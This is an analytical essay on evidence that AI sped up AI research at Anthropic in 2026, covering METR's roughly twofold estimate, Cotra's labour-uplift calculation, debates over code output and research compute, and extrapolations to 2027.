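Ord's theorem sorts curves by whether they ever reach infinity, which can be a poor guide to how fast they rise at first. Ord gives two extreme examples. In one, which has no singularity, the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, and each round multiplies capability, *A*, by 2^*A*. If the first round takes a month and *A* starts at 1, capability after just over two months is a number with 620 digits. In the other, the rounds shorten very slightly faster and the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* of a point. This process reaches a singularity after more than eight years, but after a million rounds and more than a year, it has gained only about 14 points.

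No real process would follow either curve that far. In the Solomonoff example, the three-month minimum doesn't change when speed reaches 16 times its starting value, but it delays a thousandfold speed-up by about 15 months and a millionfold one by almost four years. Whether the curve has a singularity therefore matters for forecasting how soon AI might approach physical limits, but mostly not for forecasting when AI will first outperform human researchers.

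The analysis also leaves out much of what a forecaster would need to predict a date. It treats capability as a single number and doesn't estimate how much each round adds or how short a round could become. It also omits the supply of chips, which could limit the gain from each round even if rounds were short. In reality, several feedback loops run at once at different speeds, and an improvement in one may depend on another.

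Ord's own expectations therefore rest on more than the theorem. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he found the possibility credible. He thought much depended on whether progress needs mainly small adjustments to existing methods, which AI may be able to find, or rare new ideas of a kind it hasn't yet produced. His median date for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science was 2038, but he couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months.

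He doesn't find it reassuring that a singularity is hard to reach. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability. The same lead in time would also mean a larger gap in capability. A company three months behind its rival has systems about 8% slower when speed doubles every two years, but half as fast when speed grows 16-fold a year.

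## Measuring the acceleration at Anthropic in 2026

Ord wants AI companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, but in early 2026 outsiders had little more than test scores. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from public and internal benchmarks. Up to February, the scores of its record-setting models lay close to a straight line that rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

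### How one model misled readers of the trend

Anthropic estimated the speed-up by fitting one slope to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to the models after it. The estimate depended heavily on where it put the breakpoint.

| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up | Gain in seven months at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times | 17 points |
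| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times | 39 points |

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos, so a single model largely determines the new slope in the second row. Someone who extrapolated that slope to November would have expected more than four times the gain of the old trend.

Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the usual error. This was weak evidence that Mythos was a fluke. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos, so it couldn't lower a trend based only on record-setting models. If Mythos was a larger kind of model than the Opus series, as leaked information suggested, comparing the two wasn't fair. Opus 4.7 also came out too soon after Mythos to benefit much from any help that Mythos gave Anthropic's researchers.

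In April, the scores fit either a one-time jump or a lasting increase in pace. A one-time jump of 5.8 points would bring every later milestone forward by the same five months, whereas a faster pace would bring each milestone forward by more than the one before. Only results from later models could settle which it was. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that even in November, someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step at Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models were evidence against this, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

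### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, brought those unreleased models into the public debate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen of Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

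*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR worked from Anthropic's scores for them. One of the most useful dates for METR was the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks when it reported that Anthropic was developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

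The main public evidence is the AECI. In METR's main analysis, the score has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow because it includes the uncertainty in each model's score but not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include.

The size of the measured acceleration also depends on the AECI's scale, which rests on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Under other assumptions, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. So the scores are good evidence that progress sped up, but they don't reliably show by how much.

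When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case part of the later rise isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would distort the comparison. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also inflate the speed-up, because METR measures it against that period.

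### How much of it was AI

In assessing what caused the speed-up, METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure in their November forecast.

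The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not share one view. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers had seen "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is the most useful finding for a forecaster, but it is one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

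Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for a future model. It may not have been decisive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

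The redactions make it harder to tell how late the public learned of the change. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in its public risk report in August but put it below 2 times. An unpublished version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Well-informed outsiders had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

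### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI roughly doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more, because researchers are only one of the inputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now do with it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

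The first step is to estimate how much faster algorithms improved from how much faster capabilities did. Training compute kept growing at its old pace, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. In Ho and colleagues' figures, scores had been rising by 0.55 units a year, about 0.3 from algorithms and 0.25 from compute. If scores rise by 1.1 units a year and compute still supplies 0.25, algorithms have to supply 0.85, which is 2.8 times as much as before. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, but Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the total speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

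The second step converts faster algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in labour. In the middle case, Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight (Cobb–Douglas). With compute fixed, research speed then grows with the square root of labour, so research that is 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. After some months at the faster pace, researchers have used up more of the easy improvements than they would have at the old pace. Suppose algorithms are now 1.3 times as good as they would have been, and *r*, the returns to research effort, is 1. Research effort then has to be 1.3 times as large just to keep up the same pace, and labour has to be 1.3 squared, or 1.7, times as large. This raises the uplift from 6 to 10, which is Cotra's estimate. The result is sensitive to how long the faster pace has lasted.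 If algorithms normally triple each year and now improve at 2.5 times that rate, they get 1.3 times ahead in two months and 1.5 times ahead in three, and being 1.5 times ahead gives an uplift of about 14.

A tenfold uplift is a bigger gain than having ten times as many staff, who would get in one another's way. Cotra compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, so that thinking, reading and meetings all go ten times faster too.

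The result depends mostly on the second step. The table shows how much labour it takes to make research 2.5 times as fast if the path of compute doesn't change, before allowing for harder problems.

| How labour and compute combine | Labour needed |
|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 4 times |
| Middle case, with labour's weight at 0.55 | 5.3 times |
| Middle case, equal weights | 6.3 times |
| Strong complements | no amount is enough |

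In the spring, Anthropic had estimated that doubling its rate of progress would take an uplift of about 40. In the middle case, this gives labour a weight of only 0.19, so an uplift of 12 would make progress just 1.6 times as fast. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain, and it is best read as the middle of a range that starts at about 4.

Cotra also concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic had told investors only that it might meet the threshold very soon. Cotra's conclusion depends on whether a total speedup of 1.9 times counts as 2, and on how much of that speedup must come from AI.

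### Staff estimates and code output

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In the spring, staff had put their uplift at 4 times. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought even this was very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast.

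There are good reasons to doubt staff polls. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its risks were low, and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. People also misjudge their own speed. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little practice with AI, so the result may not apply to Anthropic's staff, but an error of that kind would affect everyone in the same poll.

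Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid self-reports by starting from code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding and AI helped with nothing else, the middle-case formula is

*U* = *M*^0.5

where *M* is the growth in code output and *U* the researcher's uplift. With *M* at 8, *U* is 2.8.

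Kwa's estimate changes very little with the assumption about how well coding can replace other work. The table gives three of his cases.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (middle case) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

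In the first row, coding becomes so fast that researchers turn to other bottlenecks, and in the last they spend nearly all their time coding. The observed output is the same in both rows, and the uplift is nearly the same. This result assumes that new code is as useful as old code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, which is Kwa's rough estimate from the 2025 experiment, output has risen 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's own guess for the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5.

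That figure is for the spring and for coding alone, so it doesn't contradict an uplift of 10 in October. Under Kwa's formula, reaching 10 from coding alone would take 100 times as much code. Code output grew by 38% between the first and second quarters. Two more quarters of that growth would bring it to about 15 times the old level, and the rest of a researcher's work would then have to go more than six times as fast for the uplift to reach 10. AI may well help with planning experiments and reading results, but a sixfold gain there is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that it can't yet do the most important parts by itself. Either the uplift is well below 10 or another input contributed to it.

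### Did more chips do part of the work?

Tadepalli thinks the other input was research compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, each chip available for experiments becomes more valuable, so a company has a strong reason to buy more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can keep its training compute on the old trend while giving far more chips to experiments.

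Tadepalli's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55, so if a company matches every increase in AI labour with an equal increase in research compute, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and compute for 45%. METR credited 80% of the acceleration to AI, so labour's share of the total would then be 44%.

The same change would weaken Cotra's second step. If labour and research compute are both 2.5 times what the old trend would have given, research goes 2.5 times as fast with an uplift of only 2.5, close to Kwa's estimate for coding agents. But Anthropic may not have been able to get enough chips. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, so to reach 2.5 times the trend within a year, the company would have had to increase its research compute 7.5-fold. Most of its compute already went to research and development in the first half of 2026, so it had little left to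 shift from other uses.

A smaller increase is easier to believe. With 4 times the labour and 1.5 times the compute, research also goes about 2.5 times as fast, and labour accounts for about 80% of the speedup. Tadepalli is probably right that compute contributed something, but his figure of less than half is right only if Anthropic had adjusted almost fully.

Part of the dispute is over how to define AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, someone could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. Separating AI's contribution from compute's matters to a forecaster who wants to know what would happen on a fixed stock of chips, because compute's share would then stop growing. It also matters for policy, and Tadepalli takes his result as a reason to regulate research compute. Anthropic could settle most of the dispute by publishing how much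 compute its experiments used in each of the past three years.

### Earlier automation and an intelligence explosion

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it does. The evidence for the first claim is strong because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had thought. The second claim depends on whether the feedback loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed supply of compute.

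Davidson goes through the loop one link at a time. The link from more capable models to more research labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large rise in labour.

The next link, from labour to total research effort, is a little stronger. Progress roughly doubled without a shortage of compute, which is evidence against the view of some economists that labour and compute are strong complements. If they were, according to the table above, no amount of labour could have produced such a speed-up. A shortage could still appear later, which Davidson had always thought more likely. His argument assumes that compute did not grow faster than before, which Tadepalli disputes. If research compute did grow faster, the doubling shows much less about what labour can achieve alone.

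The last link, from research effort to better models, also looks slightly stronger to Davidson, since part of the recent progress came from methods such as reinforcement learning that proved unusually productive. He notes that someone who thinks AI added little labour has to explain the faster progress by research having become easier, which would strengthen the loop too.

Davidson concludes that either outcome is still possible. The staff polls, for what they are worth, point in the same direction. Their figure rose from 4 to 12 while the AECI gained some 15 points, which is about 8% a point, roughly half of the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues' threshold requires. Davidson expects full automation to make progress 2 to 3 times faster even if progress never accelerates after that, and he doesn't think society could handle such a pace.

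### Tasks that AI completes by itself

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. These figures measure automation more directly than a capability score does but are harder to convert into a speed. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of the merged code, according to Tom's Hardware. On the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. The success rate can't keep rising this fast for another six months, because it would pass 100%.

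Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast as the original in April 2026. If all of that speedup came from using the chips better, the original code ran at less than 2% of the chips' peak speed. Engineers have already tuned the code for real training runs, so the same skill speeds it up far less. AlphaEvolve's saving at Google, for example, was 1%.

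OpenAI's figures cover work that its researchers handed to AI. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* announced that OpenAI had met its goal of building an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published that November, that agents working unaided in October completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

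If the success rate kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach about 85% in October 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two figures gives about 84%, so the choice of curve hardly matters over one year. Whether researchers start to delegate harder work matters more. The average also hides which tasks slow research down. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

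Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's internal automation figures in the same way. His extrapolation has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. This holds only if the last tasks are no harder to automate than the recent ones, but the low rate on serving code at OpenAI suggests that some are harder.

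### What this implies for 2027

The safest use of METR's result is to extrapolate the score it measured over a short period. If the old rate was 13.6 points a year, Anthropic's best AECI score should rise by about 26 points in the year to November 2027. The alternative scales give 15 to 39 points. Even 15 points would be slightly faster than the old trend, and METR did not find a bottleneck, which is a reason not to expect a sudden stop.

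Cotra points out that the pace won't hold by itself, because people join the company at much the same rate as before while improvements get harder to find faster than before. Suppose the number of researchers and the amount of experiment compute each used to double every year, and that both carry equal weight, so research effort also doubled. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, effort has to grow by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, every year. If compute still doubles, labour has to grow 16-fold. Since the number of people only doubles, the uplift from AI has to grow eightfold every year.

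The staff poll result rose from 4 to 12 in about seven months, a rate of 6.6 times a year. Taken at face value, this is slightly too slow to sustain the doubled pace of progress. Emoji votes are too unreliable to take at face value, and faster growth in research compute would lower the required rate. But the calculation shows that if the doubled pace continued in 2027, that would already be evidence that AI was contributing more and more, because progress would slow if its contribution stayed constant.

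Cotra's own extrapolation, by contrast, is that superintelligence could arrive within a year if each gain in capability speeds up researchers further and the acceleration compounds. METR's data neither support this nor rule it out. They cover about a year of faster progress, during which the cause changed, and they give one average rate for the whole period. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, 2027 will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the multiple instead starts at two and doubles every six months, 2027 will bring more than four years' worth. The average since October 2025 would look the same today in both cases.

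The data are also weak evidence about other companies or other kinds of work. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses revenue to show how an industry total can mislead. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. Similarly, the best AI in the world could improve faster after Anthropic takes the lead, even if no company has changed its pace.

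METR's measure also covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic is beginning to run out of such tasks that its models can't do. By late 2027 the AECI may therefore be worse at detecting an acceleration than it is now. Forecasters would learn more about whether the pace is still rising from a second assessment that dated models the same way, reported research compute for each year, and kept the bottleneck analysis.
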